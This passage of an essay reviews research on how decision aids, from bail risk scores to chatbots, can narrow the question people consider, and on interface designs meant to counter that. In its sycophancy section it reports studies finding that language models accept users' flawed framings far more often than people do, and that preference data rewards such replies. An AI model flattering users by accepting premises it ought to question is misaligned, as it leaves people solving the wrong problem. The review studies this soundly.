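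This is encouraging evidence about overreliance, because the workers evidently kept considering other information, such as what the caller told them, after they saw the score. But it does not show that they were considering anything broader than the tool's two-year forecast. A worker who cared only about that forecast, and was good at making it, would also have noticed when a score looked wrong.

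*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the workers' decisions with those the county would have made by following the tool alone. Following the tool alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose families the county investigated. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, workers said they assessed the family's whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limitations.

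A smaller gap does not by itself show that the workers made better decisions, since that depends on how many children in each group needed help. It also does not show why they made them. One worker might correct the prediction by discounting a high score because a poor family has had more contact with public services and therefore has more records. Another might accept the prediction but decide against an investigation because it would frighten the children and offer the family nothing it needed, which are effects the tool does not try to predict.

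*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman et al., 2022) provides the best evidence that workers kept a different question in mind. Workers observed and interviewed for the study said they had to judge whether a child was safe now, whereas the score predicted a more distant outcome. In one invented call, a neighbour reports that a father is too drunk to stand and is alone with a toddler. The family has no records, so the score is low. In another, a school reports a missed dental appointment, and the score is high because the mother spent her own childhood in care. Even if both forecasts were accurate, a worker would be right to send someone to the first house that night.

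That reason meets both parts of the test. It also shows that workers can notice a mismatch that the tool's designers created when they chose what to predict. But the workers were not always free to act on it, and they told the researchers that pressure from the organisation also affected how they used the score.

### Why courts and experiments seem to disagree

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They did not search the literature systematically and warn that their choice of studies may have affected the result. An earlier analysis they cite, covering 22 observational studies, found small reductions in incarceration, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

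This seems to conflict with the sentencing experiments and those by Green and Chen, in which scores changed what people weighed. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the studies measured. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, the refusal rate barely changed, so a field study that counted refusals would have reported no effect. The researchers detected the change in weighing only because they measured perceived risk separately. None of the court studies did this, so in Dane County too, changes in judges' estimates of risk and in how they weighed it could have cancelled out unnoticed.

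Averages can hide large changes in other ways too. Virginia imprisoned the same proportion of nonviolent offenders as before, but not the same people. If judges use scores mainly when they are short of time, as Judge Brown did, scores may decide some cases entirely and have no effect on the others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are right that frequent overrides are hard to reconcile with blind obedience, but a judge can override one score after careful thought and follow the next without opening the file.

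Judges may also have been simplifying bail decisions before they had scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to consider many factors in setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule that used only two factors best described the decisions of three-quarters of the participants. If a judge was already ignoring the defendant's children and following the prosecutor, a score could replace the prosecutor's recommendation without narrowing the decision. A trial comparing decisions with and without a score would then find little effect, even though the judges in both groups failed to consider the whole question.

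Researchers have proposed several reasons why professionals might resist a score's influence, but have tested few of them. The most obvious is expertise, but it cannot protect them completely, because in the experiment with 340 judges, risk information changed how they treated poor and affluent defendants. In Angelova and colleagues' data, judges with more years of experience were no better at choosing whom to release, and judges who had been police officers were worse. These results concern skill at prediction, and nobody has tested whether experience helps a judge remember what the prediction leaves out.

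Judges' legal duties are a more promising explanation. Virginia's judges had a recognised reason to be lenient with young defendants, whereas the law in the mid-Atlantic city did not allow leniency on those grounds. But the two places also differed in their tools and in the decisions judges made, and no study has compared similar judges using the same score under broad and narrow legal standards. Stevenson and Doleac expect that reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions even where the law allows judges to consider only risk.

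Distrust of the tool might accidentally keep judges focused on the underlying question, since scores they ignore cannot narrow it. In Esthappan's study, judges in one county were more sceptical where they did not know the officers who prepared the scores, and judges in Virginia gradually used their scores less. Raji and Liu simulated judges who respond less to a tool as they see more mistakes, but did not observe this in court. Distrust would also give no protection against a tool that judges found accurate. Albright's study of Kentucky tested fear of blame more directly, but showed only that the pattern of decisions was consistent with that explanation.

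Judges cite lack of time more readily than any other explanation, and it would be among the easiest to test. None of these studies varied the length of hearings, but a court could randomly assign some hearings five minutes and others fifteen. It could provide a score in half of each group and ask the judge to record a reason for every decision, including those that follow the recommendation. If scores changed decisions mainly in the short hearings, and the reasons given there seldom mentioned anything except risk, that would be strong evidence that time pressure makes judges lose sight of the underlying question.

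## Chatbots that answer the question as it was put

Officials and developers choose the question that a risk tool answers, and a judge who knows this can at least notice that "will he miss court?" is narrower than "should he be released?" But chatbot users write their own questions, so the replies fit what they typed. If they typed the wrong question, a fluent and correct reply gives them little reason to reconsider the wording.

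A chatbot can also give its user a complete plan with reasons, whereas the judge still has to turn a score of "20 per cent" into an order. If Nguyen is right that a feeling of clarity makes people stop thinking, a complete plan should have this effect more strongly than a number. Unlike a printed score, though, a chatbot can ask what the user is trying to do. Kimball's statistician could have asked the corrosion engineer the same question but gave him a reprint instead.

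### A stain on the bedroom wall

Suppose Maya finds a brown patch on her bedroom wall and decides to paint over it. She asks a chatbot how to apply stain-blocking primer to plaster. She doesn't mention the patch, or that it grew during last week's rain, because she thinks of the job as painting. The chatbot's instructions are to wash the wall, let it dry, put on two thin coats and keep a window open. The instructions are correct, and she follows them carefully. The wall looks new, but in November the patch comes back because a cracked gutter is letting water into the brickwork.

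To get rid of the patch, Maya needed to find out where the water was coming from, but she had replaced that question with one about paint before she opened the chatbot. Her mistake was not overreliance, because even perfect instructions for priming plaster would have left the gutter cracked. But the good instructions made the mistake harder to notice. If they had been vague, she might have phoned her brother, a builder, who would have asked what had caused the stain.

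Programmers call it an XY problem when someone has a problem, Y, decides that X would solve it, and asks only about X. *XYBench* (2026), a test of how language models respond to such questions, notes that people do the same when they cook, sew or repair things. The researchers found these everyday cases hard to identify automatically, so they collected 102 by hand from recent public posts and their own experience. They separated the stated request from the intended one in each case, and kept only cases where answering the stated request alone would leave the underlying problem unsolved.

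*XYEval* (2026), which concerns AI agents that carry out a user's flawed suggestion, uses Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver's 1949 theory of communication to explain how an exchange like Maya's can fail even though she got exactly what she asked for. The theory distinguishes how accurately the symbols arrive, how precisely they convey the intended meaning, and how well that meaning affects conduct in the desired way. Maya's words arrived intact, but on this view the exchange failed in the other two respects, because her aim did not come across and the patch returned.

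That fairly describes Maya's case, but another user might type the same words for a good reason. Tom had his gutter mended last month and now wants to cover the old stain. His request is identical to Maya's, so a chatbot can't tell from the text which of them is asking, and questioning Tom about the cause would waste his time.

A reply could serve both of them by adding one sentence, such as "If the wall is still damp, find the leak before you paint." Suppose that one in twenty people who ask about primer has a leak and would waste ten hours without this warning. If they all act on it, the sentence saves an average of half an hour per person who asks, and takes a few seconds to read. If only one in ten thousand has a leak, it saves less than four seconds per person and is hardly worth including. A chatbot that warned about every remote possibility would make its instructions hard to find.

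### How often models accept the question

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared how often language models and people accept the assumptions in a question without challenging them. It treats this as a form of sycophancy, which it defines as excessive agreement with a user or flattery of them. The study used 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, and tested GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7, three models from Meta's Llama family and two from the French company Mistral AI. On average, the models accepted the user's framing in 90 per cent of their replies, compared with 60 per cent for people.

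In one example, someone wanted to become "more fearless" on a longboard after several bad falls and nearly being hit by a car. GPT-4o suggested ways to rebuild confidence but did not address whether the person should be less afraid. A human adviser considered that question, and replied that the person sounded normal and healthy and that fear was a good ally.

The 90 per cent figure is not an error rate. People also accepted the framing more often than not, presumably because many questions are fine as they stand, and Cheng and colleagues do not treat the human answers as correct. They used GPT-4o to label the replies, and its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83 per cent of the time. Labelling errors at that rate could explain some of the 30-percentage-point gap between chatbots and people, but probably not all of it.

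Developers train models on preference datasets, which record which of several replies people liked best. The researchers also looked for a cause in these datasets and found that they reward sycophantic replies. Someone comparing two replies to Maya, for example, would probably prefer clear instructions for priming a wall over a question about her gutters, because only Maya could have known that the gutters mattered.

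All eight of those models are now old. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) used the same framework to test GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash on romantic advice. They rewrote each of 300 problems from social media in eight ways, for example as a statement, a question or an order. These grammatical differences had no systematic effect. It mattered more whether the wording presupposed that the user was in the right.

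After each reply, the researchers asked the same follow-up question, "Are you sure?" The models accepted the user's premises more often in the second reply than in the first, although the question might have prompted them to reconsider. The conversations were very short, with only two replies, and a limit of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, left little room to question anything.

The scoring is also a weakness. The researchers scored framing mainly with another model, Claude 3 Haiku, because it agreed with human raters better than the alternatives did. Even so, its figures differed from the human ones by more than 40 percentage points for some groups of replies. The largest differences were in second replies, where its figures for acceptance were lower than the human raters'. An error in that direction would make the increase between replies look smaller than it was, so the increase is more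 credible than the exact rates.

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave 30 business scenarios to four models: Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek 3.2 Chat, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models first had to identify what was ambiguous in each scenario, and a human expert then clarified it. This improved the models' advice, especially how well it kept to the constraints of the case. The researchers also gave the models flawed instructions from a manager. Some models challenged the assumptions in these instructions and others tended to comply, so compliance is not inevitable.

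That procedure made looking for ambiguity part of the task, so it cannot show how often a model would ask questions unprompted. Even a model that asked about every ambiguity might not have helped Maya, because her request was clear. It might have asked whether she wanted an oil-based or a water-based primer. Most tests would count that as a clarifying question, but answering it would have drawn her further into choosing paint.

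### Asking for help with the problem itself

Maya never asked the chatbot what her problem was. Some users do, and several experiments have tested whether that helps.

*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* reports a randomized trial with 305 students on MBA courses. Kim, Lin and Wu (2024) registered the trial as *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making*. They planned to have students at an elite business school read a short case about a company with falling profits, identify possible causes and then list the strategic options. One group would work without a language model, a second would use one for both steps, and a third would use one only for the options.

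Students with a model produced more options. They showed less strategic focus if they had used the model while working out the problem, but not if they had used it only afterwards. According to the registration, coders would sort the options into strategic and operational ones, which is probably how strategic focus was measured. For a bus company that is losing money, dropping the airport route would be a strategic option, and negotiating cheaper fuel an operational one.

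The paper suggests that a model's account of the problem anchors everything that follows. If the model's list of causes begins with fuel prices and overtime, students will look for cheaper fuel and shorter shifts, and may never ask whether the company should serve the airport at all. This would be question substitution before anyone has compared options. But the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and the trial did not test it.

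If strategic focus means the share of options that are strategic, a less worrying possibility is that students' lists grew longer. A student who lists four options, three of them strategic, has a share of 75 per cent. With a model's help, the same student might list ten, four of them strategic. The share would then fall to 40 per cent, even though the list has one more strategic idea. Longer lists alone would not explain why focus held up in the group that used the model only later, unless those students' lists grew less.

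Another experiment had a better measure of success, because the outcome could show whose prediction was right. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people evaluated startups and predicted which of two would be more successful. Some used a language model, and some worked under time pressure. The researchers examined each person's mental representation, the simplified picture of the problem behind their prediction. Its breadth is the number of kinds of consideration it includes, and its depth is the detail within each kind. Someone who has noted a large domestic market adds depth by noting a large foreign one, and breadth by thinking about competitors.

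The researchers expected a language model to make these pictures of the problem broader but shallower. Using one changed the pictures significantly, but made no significant difference to how well people predicted which startup would succeed. People who used a model also had more information overload and felt less ownership of the analysis. So a model can change how someone sees a problem without detectably improving or worsening their decision, at least when they are choosing between two startups. The experiment gave people the question to decide rather than leaving them to work it out themselves.

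Designers often have to rethink the problem a client gives them. When a client asks for a better waiting room, a designer may conclude that the real problem is the length of the wait. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (Shin, Lucero and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of using language models for this work, with 280 participants. One was free conversation, another had the model generate new framings directly, and the third followed a theory of how designers reframe problems. Using a model did not improve the quality of the framings. It also widened the gap between experienced and inexperienced designers, and the inexperienced ones felt less in control.

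*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable of these trials, run by researchers at Bocconi University in Milan, OpenAI and other institutions. The trial tested ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes, and four of the paper's twelve authors had ties to the company. Two list it as an affiliation, a third worked there while contributing to the study, and the fourth was a paid contractor.

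The trial involved 1,053 first-year students of economics and management. They had 45 minutes to recommend, in up to 180 words, how a university could get more alumni to know about and use its merchandise shop. Students had access to ChatGPT with GPT-4o, a short training in causal reasoning, both, or neither. Raters scored the recommendations from 1 to 5. ChatGPT added about 0.86 points to a control score of 2.09. It also increased the number of ideas in each recommendation but barely changed their diversity.

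The result does not contradict the trial with MBA students, because in that trial the researchers had already chosen the problem. A student who asked whether graduates wanted university sweatshirts at all, or whether the university should offer them evening classes instead, would have raised a useful question but not answered the one the raters were scoring. Asirvatham and colleagues say their scoring penalised distance from conventional answers. The causal training made students' ideas more diverse but did not improve their scores. It also made ideas more diverse when students had ChatGPT, which suggests that people who have learned to question an explanation can keep doing so while using a chatbot.

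OpenAI's involvement is a reason to repeat the study independently, although the researchers registered their plan in advance and plainly report that they found no gain in diversity. The design is also limited because the researchers assigned whole classes to the four conditions. With only thirteen classes, differences between them could have affected the results more than the number of students suggests.

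There is still a good argument that models could help people find the right problem. Sabbah and Li (2025), in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, point out that people are not especially good at this by themselves, because they settle for the first adequate definition, look for evidence that confirms it, and prefer working on solutions to exploring problems. A model could suggest definitions they would not have considered. Sabbah and Li propose a procedure for this and illustrate it with one case from product development and one from social innovation, but they did not run an experiment. They accept that people have to judge which of the suggested problems is worth solving.

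*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) argues that no current AI agent frames the problem it is solving, because deciding which problems deserve attention is a value judgement. It proposes rewarding systems for reframing problems as well as solving them. Even if the paper is right about agents, a user could still benefit from a list of possible framings, just as a judge can benefit from a prediction without handing over the decision.

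The help that Sabbah and Li describe would have been valuable to Maya. If she had asked why a brown patch might grow in wet weather, almost any chatbot could have mentioned gutters. But she would first have had to doubt that her problem was a painting job, and people who would gain the most from help in defining a problem often believe they have already defined it.

### Means that pass for ends

The American decision analyst Ralph Keeney developed a way to catch such mistakes, which he called value-focused thinking. It starts with what people want before considering what they might do. It depends on distinguishing *fundamental objectives*, which the decision-maker cares about directly, from *means objectives*, which matter only because they help to achieve something more fundamental.

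Asking "why does that matter?" usually separates means from ends. Maya wants to cover the patch because she wants a dry, pleasant bedroom, which she wants for its own sake. Covering the patch is a means, and a poor one if the wall is wet. In the bail case, getting defendants to court matters largely because courts can then decide their cases, so a judge who treats attendance as the whole aim mistakes a means for an end. The warehouse worker's liberty and his children's welfare matter in themselves.

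The distinction also matters when adding up scores. Suppose an engineer chooses between two designs for a self-driving car by scoring each out of ten on every objective and adding up the scores. One of these objectives, a fast response, is a means objective because it matters mainly for the accidents it prevents.

| Design | Safety | Comfort | Total | Response time | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
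| A | 8 | 4 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Car B scores two points higher than car A on safety and comfort combined. Adding response time puts A ahead by one point, though it adds no new information about how safe or comfortable either car is. The safety score already includes the accidents that a quick response would prevent, so scoring response time separately counts them twice.

Simon and Siebert, in *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, tested whether language models distinguish fundamental objectives from means. They chose six published papers in which decision analysts had carefully worked out the objectives for an organisation or a policy, such as how to evacuate large buildings. They then asked GPT-4o Mini for a set of objectives in each setting, using two prompts. The first was a request that a layperson might make. The second explained what makes a good set and asked for fundamental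 objectives instead of means.

Most of the lists had 20 items, and means objectives were common in both versions. For automated driving, the lists included minimising response time and false alarms but left out speed and comfort. For evacuation, they left out the risk to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives. The detailed prompt helped very little. Simon and Siebert rated every list on nine qualities, which gave 54 scores for the comparison. The detailed prompt raised only 15 of them, ten by half a point, and lowered six.

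A user might not notice the faults in these lists, because each item looked sensible by itself and the faults appeared only when someone considered the list as a whole. On a scale from 1 to 7, the lists had median scores of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable, but 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. A user who had asked for fundamental objectives would also have had no warning that many of the items were something else.

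Keeney reviewed both evacuation lists and told the researchers that they were "better than most individuals could create", but that neither was fit for a proper decision analysis. Both remarks seem fair. The published lists came from experts who had thought at length about each problem, and few people who consult a chatbot have an expert's list. Simon and Siebert did not collect lists from ordinary people, so Keeney's opinion is the study's only evidence on how the evacuation lists compare with what most people could write.

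The ratings also depend partly on judgement. Simon and Siebert scored the lists themselves, but they first did so separately and agreed closely, and at least one author of each original paper reviewed the scores. GPT-4o Mini was a small model even when they used it, but they report broadly similar results from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2, except that Gemini consistently gave shorter lists.

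Better prompting improved the results. For two of the six settings, the researchers added Keeney's own techniques for thinking up objectives and then criticised the model's first attempt. The lists shrank to six items, with fewer means objectives and less repetition. But specialists in decision analysis wrote the criticism, and anyone able to write it was unlikely to mistake a means for an end in the first place.

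### When the answer is right

Wang argues that a writer can lose something by using a chatbot even when its answer is correct, suits the purpose and leaves nothing unclear. Wang first notes that people often discover what to ask by trying to write. Someone who can't join two passages may realise, after several attempts, that the passages answer different questions. She then has to work out how the two questions belong in one argument, a problem she could not have stated before she started.

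In Wang's main example, an author has written that a proposed mechanism explains why a certain outcome recurs. Her evidence shows only that the outcome recurs, so she has to qualify the sentence. To do this, she tries to say what the mechanism would explain if someone confirmed it, and goes back to her notes. She has filed several reports there under the heading "persistence through change", but she finds she can't say what persists or through what kind of change.

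At that point she asks a language model to revise the sentence, and it writes that the outcome recurred under the reported conditions but that this does not establish the mechanism. The new sentence is accurate and does what the passage needs, so she accepts it and leaves the reports under their old heading. If she had continued, she might have noticed that in some reports the same outcome recurs after the procedure changes, while in another a process continues but its outcome changes. These cases might need different explanations, which might have changed her whole argument.

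Wang calls this *early epistemic settlement*. The answer resolves the difficulty in the passage before the writer has finished the work that the difficulty prompted. Checking the answer doesn't prevent this, because the answer passes every check. It is also hard for the writer to decide whether to keep going, because she would have to estimate the value of a question she has not yet thought of. Someone deciding whether to read another page of a file can at least guess how likely the page is to change the decision and how much that would matter.

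The effect can also build up. Once the author accepts the sentence, it becomes part of the draft she gives the model the next time she gets stuck. Her later questions follow from the answers she has accepted, and the material she was struggling with drops out of the conversation.

Wang acknowledges that a teacher or an editor could have supplied the same sentence, but a model is available whenever the writer has difficulty, from the first paragraph to the last. Wang also contrasts the model with books and articles, whose authors had their own questions. A reader has to work out how a source bears on her argument, and doing so may change the argument. A model's reply already fits her request, so she doesn't have to do that work.

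This account of how a useful answer could prevent a better question is convincing, but it mainly covers what the author loses. She has also saved time, which she might use to work on a harder part of the argument and find an even better question there. Many unfinished attempts lead nowhere, and a writer who followed every one might never finish the article. Wang says the abandoned work might have led somewhere but doesn't estimate how often it would.

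The best evidence for the argument concerns when people start using a model. Wang cites a 2025 study by Qin and colleagues in which writers used language models to come up with ideas. Their ideas resembled the model's suggestions more closely when they used it from the beginning than when they first worked alone. This agrees with the result for the MBA students, whose focus suffered only if the model helped them work out the problem. Neither study shows that people who started alone arrived at better questions, since an idea can resemble a model's suggestion and still be good.

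### Searches that end at the summary

Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so people can get a ready-made answer without opening a chatbot. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, analysed the March 2025 web browsing of 900 adults in the United States. These users ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 16 per cent of those without one. They clicked on an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of pages with a summary and 15 per cent of those without.

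Unlike the experiments, these figures describe what people did in everyday life. But Google was more likely to show a summary when a search was long or phrased as a question, and such searches may often have a short answer that needs no further reading. The kinds of search involved could explain some of the difference between 26 and 16 per cent, but the data cannot show how much.

Ending a session is also ambiguous. Someone who wants to know how many grams are in an ounce should stop once they find out. Another person may close the browser and ask a friend, which the data would miss. Above all, browsing records show what people typed, not what they were trying to achieve. Although only Tom's gutter was mended, his records and Maya's would look the same if both had searched for how to prime a stained wall, read the summary and closed the browser.

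## Interface designs that keep the question in view

The chatbot could have asked Maya what caused the stain on her wall before giving her any instructions. A court could hide the risk score until the judge has read the warehouse worker's file. Neither change would improve the information built into the system, but the way a system presents its output can affect decisions. Adam and colleagues found that a biased model swayed people when it presented its output as advice, but not as flags.

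Designers have tried delaying the system's advice, replacing it with arguments or questions, and dividing the work into guided steps. Most of their experiments measured how well people answered a question the researchers had set. These measurements can reveal overreliance but not question substitution.

### Deciding before the advice appears

Doctors sometimes use a checklist or a deliberate pause to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. A device that interrupts quick judgement like this is called a *cognitive forcing function*. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people in the United States.

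For each picture of a meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. The advice came from a simulated AI that the researchers had set to overlook the main source of carbohydrate a quarter of the time. For a plate of salmon, rice and broccoli, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the broccoli.

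Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation at once, and one of them added a note when the AI was uncertain. In the first of three forcing designs, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the second, they made their own choice first and could then revise it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds and saw a message that the AI was processing the image. The table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

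| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Designs that forced people to think reduced overreliance on the AI, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another.

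They also brought no improvement across all the meals. The AI was wrong on three of every twelve scored meals, so the rise from 8 to 27 per cent on those meals should have added nearly 5 points to the overall figure. That figure rose by only one point, which implies that people did about 5 points worse on the meals the AI got right. This is a rough calculation from averages, and the drop could be due to chance, but it suggests that people who rejected more bad advice also rejected some good advice.

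Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly between the two. However, the people who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction might choose badly. Waiting also adds up. In a court with forty cases, 30 seconds per case would take up 20 minutes of the day.

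The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work got both the ingredient and its replacement right 2 per cent of the time without a forcing design and 11 per cent with one. For everyone else, the figure rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not a significant change.

Participants did not have to ask whether the person eating the meal should cut down on carbohydrate. Someone recovering from an illness may need the rice, but a participant who thought of that would have earned no credit. The experiment therefore shows that a pause can help people notice a wrong answer, but it did not test whether a pause helps them notice that the question is too narrow.

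In court, the effect of having judges decide before they see the risk score would probably depend on what the screen asked them. If it asked "How likely is the defendant to miss court?", the judge would still be answering the software's question. If it asked for a provisional order and the main reason for it, the judge would have to think about whether the defendant should go home. Even then, the judge might abandon a good reason once the score appeared. In Tschandl and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists and other participants made their own diagnosis first, and false probabilities still misled them.

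Buçinca and colleagues ran their experiment before ChatGPT existed, and their simulated AI made mistakes that anyone could see by looking at the plate. A pause may help less when the mistake is in a fluent paragraph on an unfamiliar subject. Studies of how people rely on newer models often vary something other than timing. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered ten questions from an American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5. The four versions showed the model's answer alone, with an explanation written by a model, with an explanation written by an expert, or with a probability for each option.

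### Arguments without a recommendation

A system can also leave out the recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), by Tim Miller, proposes that the user choose a hypothesis and the system supply evidence for and against it. The system may help by ruling out unlikely options or suggesting new ones, but the user controls which to explore. A doctor who suspects melanoma would ask what in the image supports that diagnosis and what counts against it, ask the same about a harmless mole, and then decide.

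*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working version for images of skin lesions. It uses a statistical measure called the weight of evidence, which in its simplest form is

ln [ P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*) ],

where *h* is the hypothesis and *e* is a piece of evidence. Suppose that 60 per cent of melanomas have an irregular border, compared with 20 per cent of other lesions. Seeing such a border triples the odds of melanoma, and its weight is ln 3, or about 1.1. A feature that is less common in melanomas than in other lesions has a negative weight.

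Two tests of Miller's proposal reached different conclusions. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared it with an ordinary recommendation and with an explanation alone. People who received evidence for and against their hypotheses made better decisions by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true. Giving an answer a 90 per cent chance scores 0.01 if the answer is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. They also overrelied less than people who got a recommendation, and took a similar amount of time.

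*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions. Its participants engaged little with the evidence, and their thinking resembled that of people using ordinary AI systems. The two studies differed in several ways, so it is unclear why their results disagree. Still, the second study's result points to a weakness in the proposal, because users who would skim a recommendation can skim the evidence too.

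*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared three roles for an AI adviser. The 140 participants sorted twenty short news items into business, entertainment or politics, which people could do alone with about 80 per cent accuracy. Everyone gave an answer before seeing any help. The *recommender* then named a category and highlighted the words for and against it. The *analyser* highlighted the words for and against every category and marked two as likely. The *devil's advocate* showed only the evidence against the participant's answer, even when the AI agreed with that answer, and pointed to an alternative.

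For an item about an actor suing a film studio over unpaid profits, the recommender might recommend "business". The analyser would show that "profits" suggested business and "actor" entertainment. If the participant had already chosen entertainment, the devil's advocate would show the words that counted against that choice.

The best role for the AI depended on its accuracy. When it was 90 per cent accurate, people did best with the recommender. When it was 65 per cent accurate, they did best with the analyser, although only its advantage over the devil's advocate was statistically significant. With the weaker AI, the analyser and the devil's advocate both reduced overreliance compared with the recommender. But the devil's advocate also led people to abandon correct answers, and they were reluctant to keep using it at either level of accuracy.

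These results are tentative because each of the six groups had only a little over twenty people. The measure of overreliance is also broad, since it counts every wrong final answer on items the AI got wrong, including mistakes people would have made alone. The study used language technology that predates current chatbots. A chatbot can write a full argument against someone's choice instead of highlighting words, which might make a devil's advocate more useful or just more annoying.

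Ma and colleagues suggest that a system could recommend an answer when it is confident and analyse the options when it is not. That makes sense for sorting news but would work badly for bail. The software would recommend detention most firmly when it was most confident that a man would miss court, but that confidence does not measure how much jail would harm him.

Miller's method has a related difficulty in court. A system can weigh the evidence for "He will miss court" by counting how often a fact, such as an earlier missed date, appears among people who missed court and people who did not. It can't do the same for "He should go home", because no record shows which past releases were right. Software built on court data would therefore present both sides of only the narrower question, whether he will miss court. A judge who saw two balanced columns of evidence might feel even more certain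 of having considered everything.

A language model could instead read the file and write arguments for and against release. These could mention the children and the job, but they would not be measured weights, so the judge would depend on the model to include the right arguments. If the model left out the children, it would narrow the question just as a score does.

Designers can also try to predict where the user will go wrong. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations of how the AI's reasoning differs from a person's likely answer. These improved people's own skill at the task more than ordinary explanations did, without reducing accuracy. To use this method against question substitution, designers would have to anticipate a wrong question as well as a wrong answer. The explanation might begin, "You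 may be about to detain him because one in five men like him misses court, but that figure doesn't show what detention would do."

### Questions in place of answers

Chatbots seldom question a request, but developers can instruct them to ask before they answer. In 2023, Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested an early version of this idea, a system that turned its explanations into questions. Instead of explaining that one bad experience does not prove a general rule, such a system might ask, "If one defendant missed court, does it follow that others will?" People judged the logic of statements more accurately with these questions than with explanations of what was wrong.

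Questions can reduce people's trust in the system. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants saw AI-generated questions that prompted them to evaluate the system's suggestions. Their trust fell, though they found the system less complex. Lower trust is useful if the suggestions are poor, but it could lead people to stop using a system that was helping them.

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, studied questions that prompt people to develop their own ideas. They asked 486 people in Britain to think of new uses for car features, such as cameras or speakers. One group worked without a model and another had an ordinary chat with GPT-4.1. In the other three groups, participants first wrote an idea, and the model then rewrote it, suggested changes or asked questions.

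In the questioning version, the model provided a relevant fact and an analogy from another field, and the participant thought of alternative ideas and chose one. The model then generated questions about how that idea would work. One participant's first idea was to use car cameras for video calls. After learning from the model that such cameras can work in low light and infrared, the participant changed the idea to a security system that detects threats.

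Specialists from a carmaker's innovation department rated the ideas for originality and usefulness. Participants rated how much the idea felt like their own, from 1 to 7, and how much mental effort the task took, from 0 to 100.

| How people worked | Idea quality | Ownership | Mental effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 2.68 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Model suggested changes | 2.78 | 5.24 | 58 |
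| Model asked questions | 2.96 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Model rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 5.03 | 41 |

Only the rewriting and questioning versions produced significantly better ideas than working without a model. The questioning version took far more effort than letting the model rewrite the idea, but hardly more than working without one. In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for students, and both versions again improved quality.

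Maier and colleagues also read twenty conversations from each version that used a model. When the model rewrote the idea, 90 per cent of people accepted the result without developing it further. When it asked questions, 60 per cent developed their ideas substantially and 40 per cent went further and added something new. The highest level on the researchers' scale, a radical change in the idea's purpose or audience, is closest to what Maya needed, since she had to think about water instead of paint.

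The experiment can't show how much the questions themselves contributed, because that version also supplied facts and analogies. It measured the quality of ideas rather than decisions. The researchers had also chosen the problem, so a participant who doubted that anyone needed a new use for a car speaker had no way to say so.

Other designs help users improve their own questions. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) developed *HelpCoach*, an addition to a chatbot for students learning to program web pages. It gives each question up to three stars, depending on whether the student has named both a topic and the kind of help wanted. "How do I create an object" names a topic, but not whether the student wants a hint, an example or the full answer. If either is missing, menus help the student rewrite the question, with suggestions based on the code and the conversation so far. The student can skip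 this step.

Forty students tried the chatbot, which used GPT-5.4-mini, and half of them had HelpCoach. All had already had some training in asking specific questions. In the first task, 57 per cent of the questions that HelpCoach users first drafted were specific, compared with 41 per cent in the other group. In the second task, the figures were 65 and 34 per cent. A week later, when neither group had HelpCoach, the figures were 44 and 32 per cent. That difference was not significant, though only thirty students had returned. Those who had used HelpCoach did remember more, as their scores on a six-question test were still 1.9 points above where they had started, compared with 0.3 for the others.

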